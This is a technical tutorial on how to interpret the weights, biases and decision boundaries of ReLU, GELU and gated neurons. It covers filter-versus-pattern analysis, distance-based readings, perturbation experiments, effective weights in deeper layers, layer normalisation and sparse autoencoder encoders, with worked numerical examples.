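If all inputs have the same length, the template reading is accurate. The active inputs then form a cap around u, and the output rises as the angle between the input and u shrinks.

When input lengths vary, a large output may come mostly from length. The example neuron, with weights (3, 4) and bias −10, outputs 15 on the input (3, 4), which is identical to its weight vector, but 90 on (100, −50), which points about 80 degrees away from it. No input maximizes the output, because the active side is unbounded and the output keeps growing along u. For example, the output is 240 at (30, 40) and 2,490 at (300, 400).

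Inputs with the same projection u·x get the same output, however different they are otherwise. The example neuron outputs 14 on (4, 3), (0, 6) and (104, −72). An image with 784 pixels can change in 783 independent directions without affecting the output.

For the same reason, no single neuron can be active on a bounded cluster of inputs and inactive everywhere else. A later neuron can do this by combining several earlier ones. In the plane, three are enough if their boundaries lie along the sides of a triangle around the cluster, with the active sides facing outwards, and the later neuron has three weights of −1 and a bias of 0.1. The later neuron is active only where the three outputs add up to less than 0.1, which is inside the triangle and in a narrow margin around it. In this arrangement, an input counts as part of the cluster when all three first-layer neurons are off or nearly off.

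### Weights on inputs that carry no signal

The template reading also assumes that an input with a large weight carries the feature in question. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, showed that this can be completely wrong when inputs are correlated. Suppose one sensor records a brain signal s plus interference d from the heartbeat, and a second sensor records only the interference:

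x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d.

The weights (1, −1) recover the signal exactly, because x₁ − x₂ = s. The two weights have equal magnitude, but x₂ carries none of the signal, and its weight only cancels the interference in x₁.

An input that is irrelevant on its own can even have the largest weight. In a second example, two classes of inputs have means of 1.5 and −1.5 on x₁ and the same mean on x₂. Within each class, the variances are 1.02 and 0.15 and the covariance is −0.30. The best linear classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2), so x₂ gets twice the weight of x₁ even though only the mean of x₁ differs between the classes. Including x₂ with this weight raises the correlation between the classifier's output and the class to 0.92, compared with 0.83 for x₁ alone.

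Statisticians call inputs like x₂ suppressor variables. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give a medical example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. Suppose a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, and normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model may then use age to correct the blood pressure reading, even though age alone doesn't help predict the disease. They point out that the same weights would mean something different if the inputs were independent, since the model would then be adding up separate pieces of evidence. The weights alone don't show whether the model is using an input as a correction or as evidence.

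### Recovering the pattern from the covariance

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues distinguish between a filter and a pattern. The filter is the weight vector w, which specifies how to combine the inputs to get z. The pattern is a vector a that describes how the inputs vary along with z. To find it, subtract the mean from the inputs and from z, and write

x = az + ε,

where ε is the part of the input that is uncorrelated with z. Taking the covariance of both sides with z gives Cov(x, z) = a·Var(z). Since z is a weighted sum of the inputs, Cov(x, z) = Σw and Var(z) = wᵀΣw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the inputs. So

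a = Σw/(wᵀΣw).

Each entry of a is the slope of the best straight-line prediction of the corresponding input from z. In the heartbeat example, suppose s and d are independent, with variances 1 and 4. Then x₁ has variance 5, x₂ has variance 4 and their covariance is 4. Multiplying Σ by (1, −1) gives (5 − 4, 4 − 4) = (1, 0). Dividing by the variance of z, which is 1, gives the pattern (1, 0), which correctly shows that only the first sensor carries the signal.

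The example neuron's pattern can change completely while its weights stay at (3, 4). Here both inputs have variance 1:

| Covariance of the inputs | Σw | Variance of z | Pattern a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (5, 5.5) | 37 | (0.14, 0.15) |
| 0 | (3, 4) | 25 | (0.12, 0.16) |
| −0.5 | (1, 2.5) | 13 | (0.08, 0.19) |
| −0.75 | (0, 1.75) | 7 | (0, 0.25) |
| −0.9 | (−0.6, 1.3) | 3.4 | (−0.18, 0.38) |

With a covariance of −0.75, the first input is uncorrelated with z even though its weight is 3. With −0.9, the first input tends to be lower when z is higher, despite its positive weight. The pattern points along u whenever u is an eigenvector of Σ, meaning that multiplying u by Σ changes only its length. This is always the case when the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variances, as in the second row.

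Scalp recordings provided a physical test, because the correct map for a brain rhythm should resemble the smooth map of voltages that a plausible electrical source in the brain would produce across the scalp. Haufe and colleagues extracted five rhythms and fitted one source to each. The correlations between the fitted maps and the patterns were between 0.96 and 0.98, compared with only 0.27 to 0.56 for the weight vectors.

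### Patterns for ReLU neurons

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, apply the same argument to individual neurons in ReLU networks. They call the irrelevant variation in the input the distractor. The weight vector must be perpendicular to the distractor's direction to cancel it. If the distractor lies along (1, 1), the weights must be a multiple of (1, −1), and if it lies along (1, 2), they must be a multiple of (2, −1). With two inputs, changing the signal's direction affects only the length and sign of the weight vector.

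If the irrelevant variation is equally large in every direction, no choice of weights can cancel it. The shortest weight vector that gives the right response to the signal then points along the signal, so the weights can be read as a template for the signal.

To find out which case applies in practice, Kindermans and colleagues examined every neuron in VGG16, an image classifier. For each neuron, they took a candidate direction and removed from every input the part along it that would account for the neuron's pre-activation. They then tested how well a linear combination of what remained could predict the pre-activation. Directions learned from the data left less information about the pre-activation behind than the weight vectors did. The learned directions were chosen to do well on this measure, but the weight vectors would have done equally well if they had pointed the same way. The result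 therefore shows that many weight vectors pointed in a different direction from the learned ones.

Variation in z on the inactive side doesn't affect the output, so it makes sense to estimate a ReLU neuron's pattern from the inputs that activate it. *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients* (2020) describes a version of the method that averages over the active side. For Gaussian data, calculating the covariance from active inputs alone gives the same pattern as using all inputs, because the average input at a given z changes linearly with z. The two estimates can differ when the data fall into groups, for example when a neuron is active on only one group.

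### Whether to report the weights or the pattern

Whether to use the unit normal u or the pattern depends on the question. The unit normal gives the boundary and shows how z changes if someone edits the input directly. In the heartbeat example, raising x₂ by 1 and leaving x₁ alone lowers z by 1. The pattern shows what the inputs tend to look like when z is high, and therefore where the signal appears in the data. If the heartbeat gets stronger, both sensor readings rise together and z stays the same.

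A caption such as "this neuron detects vertical edges" is a statement about the data, so justifying it requires the pattern as well as u. A quick check is the angle between the two, which is 0 degrees in the second row of the table above and 37 degrees in the fourth.

Haufe and colleagues list popular explanation methods, including SHAP, LIME and integrated gradients, that can mark suppressors as important. For example, a model may give weight to a person's sex only to remove its effect on another input. Haufe and colleagues conclude that such methods can't reliably show whether a model relies on the right evidence. This is a strong objection to treating the weights as evidence about the outside world, but the weights still correctly describe how the model responds to edited inputs.

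A pattern describes only one data set and may change with another. If two signals are correlated, the pattern for one will also include inputs that carry the other. The signs of a pattern's entries can depend on arbitrary choices, such as which class counts as positive, so *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* converts its weights into patterns but reports only the size of each entry.

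A whole network's output is not a linear function of its inputs, so no single pattern describes the relation between them. In *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) approximate the network near one input by a linear function and compute a pattern from the training inputs nearby. They tested this on artificial images whose relevant pixels they knew. Their method clearly beat the other explanation methods on the two nonlinear tasks, but when the shapes moved and rotated against a correlated background, simple edge detectors did as well or better.

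The method needs enough training data in a neighbourhood wide enough to reveal the correlations. The proof that suppressors get zero importance uses the covariances of the whole data set. In a very small round neighbourhood, the weighted data vary about equally in all directions, so the pattern reverts to the raw weights.

### Oursland's reading: a small output means closeness

*Interpreting Neural Networks through Mahalanobis Distance* (Oursland, 2024) offers an alternative that begins with units that output the absolute value |z| instead of max(0, z). It shows that such a unit can measure how many standard deviations an input is from the centre of a cluster along one direction. If the cluster has mean μ and standard deviation σ along a unit vector v, the weights are v/σ and the bias is −v·μ/σ. A cluster with mean (2, 1) and a standard deviation of 0.2 along (0.6, 0.8) gives weights (3,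 4) and bias −10, as in the example neuron. The input (4, 3) is 2.8 units from the mean in that direction, which is 14 standard deviations, so the unit outputs 14. An output of zero means that the input is level with the cluster's centre along v.

A ReLU unit measures distance on only one side of its boundary. Oursland's ReLU version puts the boundary just outside the cluster. More recently, *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (Oursland, 2026) treats the entire half-space where the output is zero as the learned reference set. This is geometrically exact, because an active neuron's output is proportional to the input's distance from that half-space. But the half-space is unbounded, as is the active side. The example neuron outputs 0 at both (1, 1) and (−1000, −1000), so a zero output doesn't identify a cluster either.

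Oursland acknowledges that the network performs the same calculations under either reading, and that negative weights in the next layer can turn one kind of signal into the other. The triangle construction above does this. An experiment can still test whether the rest of the network depends more on small outputs or on large ones.

Oursland (2026) trained a single layer of 64 ReLU units on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with an objective that rewards a low output from at least one unit on each image. Other terms in the objective keep units from becoming constant or redundant. The weights came to look like whole digits, and a linear classifier using the 64 outputs reached 93.4% accuracy. A network can therefore learn useful features when its objective makes a low output mean a match, but this result doesn't show that ordinary training gives low outputs the same meaning.

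### The MNIST perturbation experiment

Oursland trained networks in the ordinary way, then tested them by changing the hidden units' values. Each network had a linear layer that received the 784 pixels, a step for altering the pre-activations that did nothing during training, a ReLU, and a second linear layer with one score for each of the ten digits. Each network trained for 5,000 passes through the data, using all the images for every update, and Oursland repeated the experiment 20 times. The ReLU networks averaged 98.3% accuracy on the training images and 95.6% on the test images.

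Oursland then made three kinds of edit to all the hidden units at once. The first multiplied every pre-activation by the same factor. The second capped each unit at a percentage of its maximum. The third shifted each unit by a percentage of its range, while rescaling it so that the top of the range stayed in place. This moved the boundary but had little effect on the largest outputs. A negative offset makes the active side smaller and a positive one makes it larger. The accuracies are for the training images, because Oursland wanted to test the features learned from them:

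| Edit to every hidden unit | Size | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| none | – | 98.33 |
| scale | 1000% | 98.33 |
| scale | 50% | 98.33 |
| scale | 10% | 98.10 |
| scale | 1% | 75.33 |
| cap | 75% of maximum | 98.33 |
| cap | 50% of maximum | 98.14 |
| cap | 10% of maximum | 87.56 |
| offset | −10% of range | 96.55 |
| offset | −3% of range | 98.13 |
| offset | +2% of range | 98.14 |
| offset | +10% of range | 96.31 |
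| offset | +25% of range | 81.60 |
| offset | +50% of range | 32.54 |

Accuracy stayed close to its original level when the pre-activations shrank to a tenth or grew tenfold, but it tolerated offsets only between about −3% and +2%. Networks with absolute-value units were even more sensitive to offsets and fell below 99% accuracy outside −1% to +1%. Oursland concludes that the networks depend on distances from the boundary and not on the size of large activations.

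The scaling result is weak evidence for this, because it follows almost entirely from how the network is built. Multiplying every pre-activation by a positive number multiplies the hidden layer's contribution to each digit's score by the same number. The order of the scores can change only because the output biases are not scaled.

Suppose the hidden layer contributes 3 to one digit's score and 2 to another's, and their output biases are 0 and 0.5. The totals are 3 and 2.5, so the first digit scores higher. If the contributions are multiplied by 10 and the biases stay fixed, the totals are 30 and 20.5, and the first digit still scores higher. If the contributions are divided by 10 instead, the totals are 0.3 and 0.7, and the second digit scores higher. Oursland considers a similar explanation based on the normalisation of the scores, but objects that it doesn't account for the drop in accuracy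 at very small scales, which fixed output biases would explain.

The offsets lack this protection, and their effects add up. Suppose a layer has 100 active units, each with a range of 10 and an outgoing weight of 0.1 to some digit. A 2% offset raises each unit's output by up to 0.2. This changes the digit's score by at most 0.02 per unit, but by as much as 2 across all 100. The scaling and offset percentages therefore aren't comparable. A fairer test would scale each unit by a different random factor, or shift one unit at a time.

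Capping is more informative because it removes differences between large outputs. But a unit's maximum comes from its most extreme input, so a cap at half the maximum may leave most outputs unchanged. The 10% cap is probably the best evidence that exact output sizes aren't essential, since accuracy was still 87.6%. However, that result also fits a template reading in which the main information is whether the neuron is on. Oursland accepts that the experiment can't rule out the usual reading, partly because nobody has defined that reading precisely enough.

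A follow-up experiment in *Neural Networks Learn Distance Metrics* (Oursland, 2025) gave mixed evidence on whether networks prefer to learn distances. When a ReLU was added after the digit scores, so that the correct digit had to have a high positive output, accuracy fell to roughly half. When a further step reversed the sign, so that the correct digit had to have a low output before the reversal, accuracy returned to within about a percentage point of the ordinary network's. With absolute-value units, however, accuracy was normal when the correct digit had the high output and several points lower when it had the low one.

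Oursland attributes the ReLU failure to dead output units. A third of them were off on every input, and about half were active on fewer than 5% of inputs. Each output unit should be low for nine digits out of ten, so training can easily push it below zero on every input. This problem with training ReLU output units provides little evidence about what hidden neurons represent.

### Boundaries through training points

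*From Complexity to Clarity*, mentioned earlier, provides a stronger mathematical basis for reading the output as a distance. It shows that neurons in certain optimal networks measure distance from a boundary through training points. In the plane, two training points determine this boundary. If they are (2, 1) and (−2, 4), the boundary is the example neuron's. With d inputs and a bias, the boundary passes through d training points.

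The result is exact in some cases and approximate in others. With one input and one hidden layer, at least one optimal network has all its boundaries at training points, though others may not. With more inputs, the result is exact for neurons without biases when the penalty is based on the absolute values of the weights. Each boundary then passes through the origin and d − 1 other points, which may be training points or points on the coordinate axes.

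With ordinary weight decay, networks of this form are nearly optimal if the data vectors point in sufficiently varied directions. For Gaussian data, a tolerance of ε requires a number of examples proportional to d/ε⁴, where d is the number of inputs. If we ignore the constant factor, a network with 784 inputs would need about 12,500 examples for ε = 0.5 and 7.8 million for ε = 0.1.

Such a neuron outputs zero on the training points that determine it, so a list of its most strongly activating examples would leave out all of them. These points need not be prototypes of a concept. With one input, the optimal network is a sum of ramps, and each neuron changes the slope of the fitted curve at one training point. It doesn't act as a template or measure how closely an input resembles a typical example.

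You can check whether a trained network is close to one of these optima by computing the signed distances of the training points from each neuron's boundary. If a first-layer neuron with 784 inputs has this form, its boundary should pass through about 784 training points, apart from small numerical errors.

### Checks on a single neuron

A first step is to compare the inputs with the largest outputs, the inputs closest to the boundary on each side, and a random sample of active inputs. If u is a useful template, the inputs with the largest outputs should share a feature that is less common in the random sample. Repeating the ranking with u·x divided by the length of x can show whether those inputs are simply the longest ones. If the inputs near the boundary have something in common that other inputs with similar labels lack, the boundary itself may be meaningful.

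The next step is to look at the outgoing weights. If A and B are the only classes and a neuron's outgoing weights to them are 2 and −3, raising its output by 1 increases A's lead over B by 5. Calling a high output evidence for A is then the same as calling a low output evidence for B. The signs of the weights can't decide between these two readings, because adding the same number to both weights, to get (5, 0) or (0, −5), doesn't change the softmax probabilities. With more than two classes, subtracting the average outgoing weight from each weight shows which classes a higher output favours and which it counts against.

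Finally, you can edit only this neuron, capping its large outputs in one test and lowering its bias in another. Both edits should change its output by the same mean squared amount. For example, if its outputs on four inputs are 1, 2, 3 and 10, capping them at 8 changes one output by 2, and lowering the bias by 1 changes all four by 1, so the total squared change is 4 in both cases. If the cap does more damage to the network's predictions, the network depends on differences between large outputs. If lowering the bias does more damage, you can check whether the errors are concentrated in the slab between the old and new boundaries, where the neuron switched off. If they are spread over all the active inputs, the cause may be the general drop in output rather than the position of the boundary.

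## Read neurons in deeper layers

A deeper neuron's boundary is a hyperplane in the space of the previous layer's outputs. If h is the vector of those outputs, the pre-activation is z = w·h + b, and u and b̂ give the boundary's direction and distance in that space. In *Geometric Approaches to Increase the Expressivity of Deep Neural Networks*, Cha, Oh and Ye (2020) use this to interpret the values in each layer as an input's distances from a set of hyperplanes, each multiplied by the length of a weight vector.

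At the origin of this space, every neuron in the previous layer is inactive. ReLU outputs are never negative, so h always lies in the non-negative orthant, the part of the space where no coordinate is below zero. With two neurons in that layer, this is the upper-right quarter of the plane.

The previous layer may therefore be unable to output the foot point. With weights (3, −4) and bias −10, the foot point is (1.2, −1.6), but a ReLU cannot output −1.6. The nearest boundary point in the nonnegative orthant is (3.33, 0), so the boundary is effectively 3.33 units from the origin instead of 2.

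The points where the boundary crosses the axes are often easier to interpret. If neuron j is the only active earlier neuron, a deeper neuron with a positive weight wⱼ and a negative bias b activates when neuron j's output hⱼ exceeds −b/wⱼ. With weights (3, 4) and bias −10, the deeper neuron activates when the first earlier neuron alone outputs more than about 3.33, or the second alone outputs more than 2.5.

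A layer may also be unable to produce some points in the orthant. Vallin and colleagues show that a layer can produce every non-negative output vector if it has as many neurons as inputs and its weight vectors are linearly independent. A layer with more neurons than inputs can produce only some of them.

### Neurons that never change state

If a deeper neuron has no positive weight and its bias is zero or negative, it is inactive on every input, because each term wⱼhⱼ is at most zero and so z is at most b. If it has no negative weight and its bias is positive, z is at least b and the neuron is always active. For example, a first-layer neuron with weights (−3, −4) and bias −1 is active at (−1, −1), but a neuron with the same weights and bias behind a ReLU layer is never active because its inputs can't be negative.

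Brownlowe, Cornwell and colleagues (2025), in *Stably Unactivated Neurons in ReLU Neural Networks*, calculate how often random parameters make a neuron stably unactivated, meaning that it outputs zero on every input and still does after any sufficiently small change to the network's parameters. A second-layer neuron is stably unactivated if its weights and bias are all negative. If the parameters come from a distribution symmetric around zero, the probability that they are all negative is 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, where n is the number of first-layer neurons.

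They prove that this is the exact probability that a neuron is stably unactivated when the first layer has no more neurons than the network has inputs. With d inputs and d + 1 first-layer neurons, the probability rises to (2ᵈ + 1)/4ᵈ⁺¹. For two inputs and three first-layer neurons, the probability is 7.8%, compared with 6.25% for all-negative parameters alone.

The difference comes from neurons whose boundary crosses the orthant but misses the points the first layer can output. For example, suppose a network has one input x and two first-layer neurons that output max(0, x) and max(0, x − 1). The second output never exceeds the first, so a second-layer neuron with weights (−2, 1) and bias −1 is never active, despite its positive weight.

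Brownlowe and colleagues conjecture that, however wide the first layer is, the probability stays above some constant multiple of 1/4ᵈ. They tested this for two to seven inputs, with 100,000 random networks for each combination of input size and width, and the results agreed with the conjecture. Because the test sampled inputs, it could miss a small active region, so they repeated it with slightly altered parameters to reduce false positives.

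They also prove that the probability is higher in later layers. But at the start of training, it is negligible for a second-layer neuron in a network of ordinary size, such as 1/2⁵¹³ with 784 inputs and 512 first-layer neurons. Training can still make such neurons more common by pushing many weights below zero. Checking the signs of a neuron's parameters finds the simplest cases, but a neuron that passes this check may still be inactive on all the data.

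### The effective weight and bias

To describe a second-layer neuron in terms of the network's input x, start with a region where no first-layer neuron changes state. Let first-layer neuron j have weight vector aⱼ and bias cⱼ. It outputs aⱼ·x + cⱼ if it is active in the region and zero otherwise. Substituting these outputs into z gives

z = (Σ wⱼaⱼ)·x + (b + Σ wⱼcⱼ),

where both sums run over the active first-layer neurons. The first bracket is the effective weight and the second is the effective bias. For a third-layer neuron, repeat the calculation with the second layer's effective weights and biases in place of aⱼ and cⱼ. Villani and McBurney write the general formula as a product of weight matrices, with a matrix of zeros and ones between layers to remove the inactive neurons.

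Hinz and van de Geer prove that freezing the neurons' states in this way gives the correct pre-activations at every input that produces those states. At other inputs, the formula may give the wrong value.

Effective parameters also avoid the scaling problem of deeper layers, because rescaling an earlier neuron leaves the products wⱼaⱼ and wⱼcⱼ unchanged.

The disadvantage is that one neuron can have many effective weights and biases. With two inputs, the boundaries of ten first-layer neurons are ten lines, which divide the plane into at most 56 regions. A second-layer neuron that takes their outputs can therefore have up to 56 different pairs of effective weight and bias.

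### A worked example

Suppose the first layer computes h₁ = max(0, x₁ + 2) and h₂ = max(0, x₂), and a second-layer neuron has pre-activation z = h₁ + h₂ − 1. The lines x₁ = −2 and x₂ = 0 divide the input plane into four regions:

| Region | Active earlier neurons | Effective weight | Effective bias | Boundary in this region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ > −2, x₂ ≤ 0 | first | (1, 0) | 1 | x₁ = −1 |
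| x₁ > −2, x₂ > 0 | both | (1, 1) | 1 | x₁ + x₂ = −1 |
| x₁ ≤ −2, x₂ > 0 | second | (0, 1) | −1 | x₂ = 1 |
| x₁ ≤ −2, x₂ ≤ 0 | neither | (0, 0) | −1 | none |

The neuron's own bias is −1, but the neuron is active at the input origin, where h₁ = 2, h₂ = 0 and z = 1. The negative bias only means that the neuron is inactive when both earlier neurons are inactive. The effective bias of the region that contains the origin is +1, and its sign gives the neuron's state at the origin. The effective bias of another region may have the wrong sign, as in the third row.

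The boundary runs up the line x₁ = −1 to the point (−1, 0), then diagonally to (−2, 1), then left along x₂ = 1. It is a bent surface made of flat pieces, which Grigsby and Lindsey call a bent hyperplane in *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements and the topological expressiveness* (2020).

The boundary's two bends are where it meets the lines x₂ = 0 and x₁ = −2. Rolnick and Körding show that a deeper neuron's boundary can bend only where it meets an earlier neuron's boundary. They also prove that it always bends there if the network computes different linear functions on the two sides of the earlier boundary. So if two boundaries cross and only one bends, the one that bends belongs to the later layer.

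*Convexity in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) lists the possibilities for each of the four regions formed when two first-layer lines cross: the deeper neuron's boundary can be absent, cross the region as a segment or a ray, or fill it. Here, if the neuron's bias were 0 instead of −1, z would be zero throughout the lower-left region, so the boundary would fill it. For this reason, *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) defines the bent hyperplane as the place where the neuron's behaviour changes, not as every point where z = 0. The two definitions agree for almost all parameter values, but zero biases are a common exception.

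*Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (2026) describes how a bent boundary still separates the inputs where z is positive from those where it is negative. But the active part is no longer a half-space. A first-layer neuron that is active at two points is also active everywhere on the line segment between them. The example neuron is active at (0, −5) and (−5, 2), where z = 1, but inactive halfway between them at (−2.5, −1.5), where both earlier neurons are off.

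### Distances to a bent boundary

The distance formula can give the wrong answer when we apply it to effective parameters. For the middle piece of the boundary, the effective weight is (1, 1) and the effective bias is 1, so the formula gives a distance of 1/√2, or about 0.71, from the origin. But the closest point on the line given by these parameters is (−0.5, −0.5), which is outside the region where they apply. The nearest point on the actual boundary is (−1, 0), at distance 1.

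The formula can also overestimate the distance. At (−1.9, −0.1), only the first earlier neuron is active and z = −0.9, so the formula gives 0.9. But the diagonal piece in the neighbouring region is only 0.71 away, at (−1.4, 0.4).

The distance given by the formula is exact if the nearest edge of the input's region is at least that far away. At (−0.5, −2), for example, the formula gives 0.5 and the nearest edge is 1.5 units away. If the edge is closer than the formula's distance, the distance to the edge is a lower bound on the distance to the neuron's boundary, because the neuron cannot change state before the input reaches the edge.

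*Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (Woods, Ryan and Alexander, 2026) uses these regions to explain a network's decisions. For a given input, the method records every neuron's state and derives the inequalities that define the region. It then adds the conditions under which the network chooses its output over the alternatives, and removes redundant inequalities. To explain why the network did not choose another output, the method searches neighbouring regions until it finds one where the network chooses that output.

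Woods and colleagues describe each neuron as dividing the input space with a hyperplane. For deeper neurons, this is true only within one region, so the inequalities must use effective weights and biases.

### Units behind layer normalisation

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, usually normalise a vector before passing it to a layer. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation σ. It then multiplies each entry by a learned gain and adds a learned shift. RMS normalisation omits the subtraction and divides by the root mean square of the entries instead.

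*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) shows how to fold most of this into the next layer's weights and biases. For one unit with weight vector w and bias b:

1. Multiply each weight by the gain for the same entry.
2. For layer normalisation, subtract the average of the resulting weights from each of them. Call the result w′.
3. Add the dot product of the original w and the shift vector to b. Call the result b′.

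The pre-activation is then z = w′·x/σ + b′, where x is the vector before normalisation. Step 2 works because subtracting the mean of x from x gives the same dot product as subtracting the mean of the weights from the weights.

Suppose w = (2, 1, 1) and b = −1, with gains (2, 1, 1) and shifts (1, 0, −0.5). Step 1 gives (4, 1, 1), step 2 gives w′ = (2, −1, −1), and step 3 gives b′ = −1 + 1.5 = 0.5. The folded bias is positive even though the raw bias is negative. For x = (3, 0, 0), σ is 1.41 and z = 6/1.41 + 0.5 = 4.74, which matches the full calculation.

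The mean subtraction can also be built into the layer before the normalisation. If layer normalisation directly follows a linear layer, *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) centres that layer's weights, so RMS normalisation gives exactly the same result as layer normalisation did.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) points out that the weights can't exactly reproduce the division by σ, because σ changes with the input. One solution is to treat x/σ as the unit's input. The boundary is then flat, and the inputs all have the same length (after centring, for layer normalisation), so the spherical-cap reading applies.

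Another option is to hold σ at its value for one input. This gives a flat boundary in the original space, |b′|σ/‖w′‖ from the origin. In the example, the distance is 0.29 for x = (3, 0, 0) and 2.9 for (30, 0, 0), so one distance cannot describe the unit for both inputs. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* removes the problem in models up to the size of GPT-2 XL by replacing each normalisation with a linear function, one layer at a time, and fine-tuning to compensate.

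Neither approach describes the unit as a function of the model's original input. Attention, the step that combines information from different positions in a text, is not piecewise linear, so the whole path from the input to the unit has no effective weight and bias.

### Sparse autoencoder encoders

The encoder of a ReLU sparse autoencoder is a single layer of ReLU units. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) consider an encoder that first subtracts a learned centre p from its input x. They write its pre-activations as W(x − p) + e, where e is a list of biases. This equals Wx + (e − Wp), so the bias to use for distances from the origin is e − Wp.

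Zhang and colleagues treat a concept as a set of examples and ask when one ReLU unit can be active on exactly those examples. For a finite data set, it can if and only if the convex hull of the concept's examples does not meet the convex hull of the remaining examples. In the plane, the convex hull of a set of points is the region inside a rubber band stretched around them.

If a concept counts as present only when several units are all active, those units can pick out a cluster surrounded by other examples, which a single unit cannot do. This works as long as none of the other examples lies inside the cluster's convex hull. If (4, 3) and (0, 6) belong to the concept but their midpoint (2, 4.5) does not, no such group of units works, because every unit that is active on both points is also active on the midpoint. Even when suitable units exist, training may not find them.

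Some encoders use JumpReLU units, which output z = w·x + b when z exceeds a threshold τ, and zero otherwise. *SplInterp* (2025) shows that this moves the boundary to w·x = τ − b. With weights (3, 4), bias −10 and τ = 5, the boundary is 3 units from the origin, compared with 2 for a ReLU. The output jumps from 0 to 5 at the boundary, while a ReLU's output rises gradually from zero.

A Top-K encoder keeps only the k largest pre-activations, so whether a unit is active also depends on the other units. Suppose k is 1 and a second unit has weights (0, 2) and bias −2. At (0, 3), the first unit's pre-activation is 2 and the second's is 4, so the first is off even though its pre-activation is positive. Zhang and colleagues note that the set of inputs that activate a Top-K unit can consist of several separate pieces. The unit's weights and bias give only a half-space that contains these pieces.

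### GELU and gated units

Many language models use smooth functions instead of the ReLU. GELU multiplies z by the probability that a standard Gaussian number is below z, and Swish multiplies z by an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. Both are close to z when z is large and close to zero when z is very negative. When z is moderately negative, they fall slightly below zero. GELU's minimum is about −0.17, at z = −0.75.

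The hyperplane z = 0 still has the same direction and distance, and all inputs on a given parallel hyperplane still get the same output. But the unit now changes sign at z = 0 instead of switching off there. The larger ‖w‖ is, the narrower the transition. With weights (3, 4) and bias −10, z goes from −3 to 3 within 0.6 units on either side of the hyperplane. With weights (0.3, 0.4) and bias −1, the same change takes 6 units on either side.

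With a ReLU, multiplying the second neuron's output by 10 would make it identical to the first neuron's. With GELU, the multiplied output is −1.15 at (1, 1), while the first neuron's output is −0.004. Two GELU neurons with the same u and b̂ can therefore compute different functions, even after we adjust their outgoing weights, so a full description must include ‖w‖.

Many recent language models use gated units, which have two input weight vectors. A SwiGLU unit with gate vector g and linear input vector v computes

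Swish(g·x) × (v·x),

and multiplies its output vector by the result. The biases are often absent, as in this formula, so both hyperplanes pass through the origin of the normalised input space. Where g·x is large and positive, the output has the same sign as v·x. Where it is very negative, the output is usually close to zero.

Even with a ReLU as the gate, a gated unit's output would be a product of two linear functions on the gate's active side. Villani and McBurney point out that such products lead to higher-order expressions instead of linear ones. The unit therefore has no single effective weight and bias, but we can read its two hyperplanes separately.

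In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Gerstner and Schütze (2025) analyzed the weights of gated units in 12 language models. They measured the cosine of the angle between each of a unit's input vectors and its output vector, and counted a cosine above 0.5 or below −0.5 as a clear relation. In Llama-3.2-3B, 25% of units had a clear relation between the output vector and at least one input vector. In layers 7 to 11, the share reached 50%. Most of these units reinforced the direction they detected with the input vector v. In the last few layers of all the models, output vectors tended to point against v, so the units there tended to remove what they detected.

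The sign of v has to be read together with the output vector, because reversing both leaves the unit's effect unchanged. Reversing g does change the unit.

Gerstner and Schütze also found units whose gate and linear input vectors are nearly perpendicular but seem to detect the same concept, which they call double checking. For example, the gate vector g = (1, 0) and the linear input vector v = (0, 1) are perpendicular, but each is only 45 degrees from (1, 1). A unit with these vectors responds strongly and positively only when both entries of the input are positive, so this response covers a quadrant rather than the half-space of a ReLU neuron.

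The quadrant is only approximate, because Swish is slightly negative when g·x is negative. The unit outputs 0.73 at (1, 1), but it also outputs 0.27 at (−1, −1), where both factors are negative and their product is positive. Perpendicular vectors are weak evidence of double checking, since random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. The stronger evidence is that both vectors are close to the same third direction.

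To find such directions, Gerstner and Schütze compared the weight vectors with the vectors the model uses to predict each word. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) also studies weights in this form. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) gives another reason to study individual neurons. In it, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement, and that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do.

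Swish's slightly negative outputs can affect what a unit does. Judging by its weights, one unit in OLMo-7B seems to suppress the prediction "again". But after words such as "once", where "again" is a plausible continuation, g·x is slightly negative and v·x is positive, so the unit promotes "again". If we treated Swish as a ReLU, we would predict no effect. Gerstner and Schütze chose this unit and five others partly because they were easy to interpret, and all six are in the model's last few layers, so they don't show how common this behaviour is.

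## Explain why a trained neuron's bias is negative, zero or positive

A trained neuron's bias is its starting value plus all the changes from training. For example, a bias that starts at zero and changes by −0.3, +0.1 and −0.2 ends at −0.4. A gradient step on one input lowers the bias if the neuron is active on that input and lowering the neuron's output would reduce the network's error.

A bias that started at zero ends up negative if training lowered it more than it raised it. This can happen for several reasons, some of which also affect the weights.

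### Growth from zero

Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, report that biases that start at zero grow during normal training. They explain that regions of the input space collapse if every bias is exactly zero, and in their own experiments they drew each starting bias from a Gaussian with variance 10⁻⁶. That is a standard deviation of 0.001, so with weight vectors of length about 1.41, a typical first-layer boundary starts about 0.0007 units from the origin.

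They also show that multiplying all the biases in a network by the same positive number c enlarges the pattern of regions by a factor of c but doesn't change their number. So bias growth matters only relative to the size of the inputs. For example, if a neuron's weight vector has length 1, a bias of −0.4 switches the neuron off for every input of length 0.1 but makes little difference for inputs of length 100.

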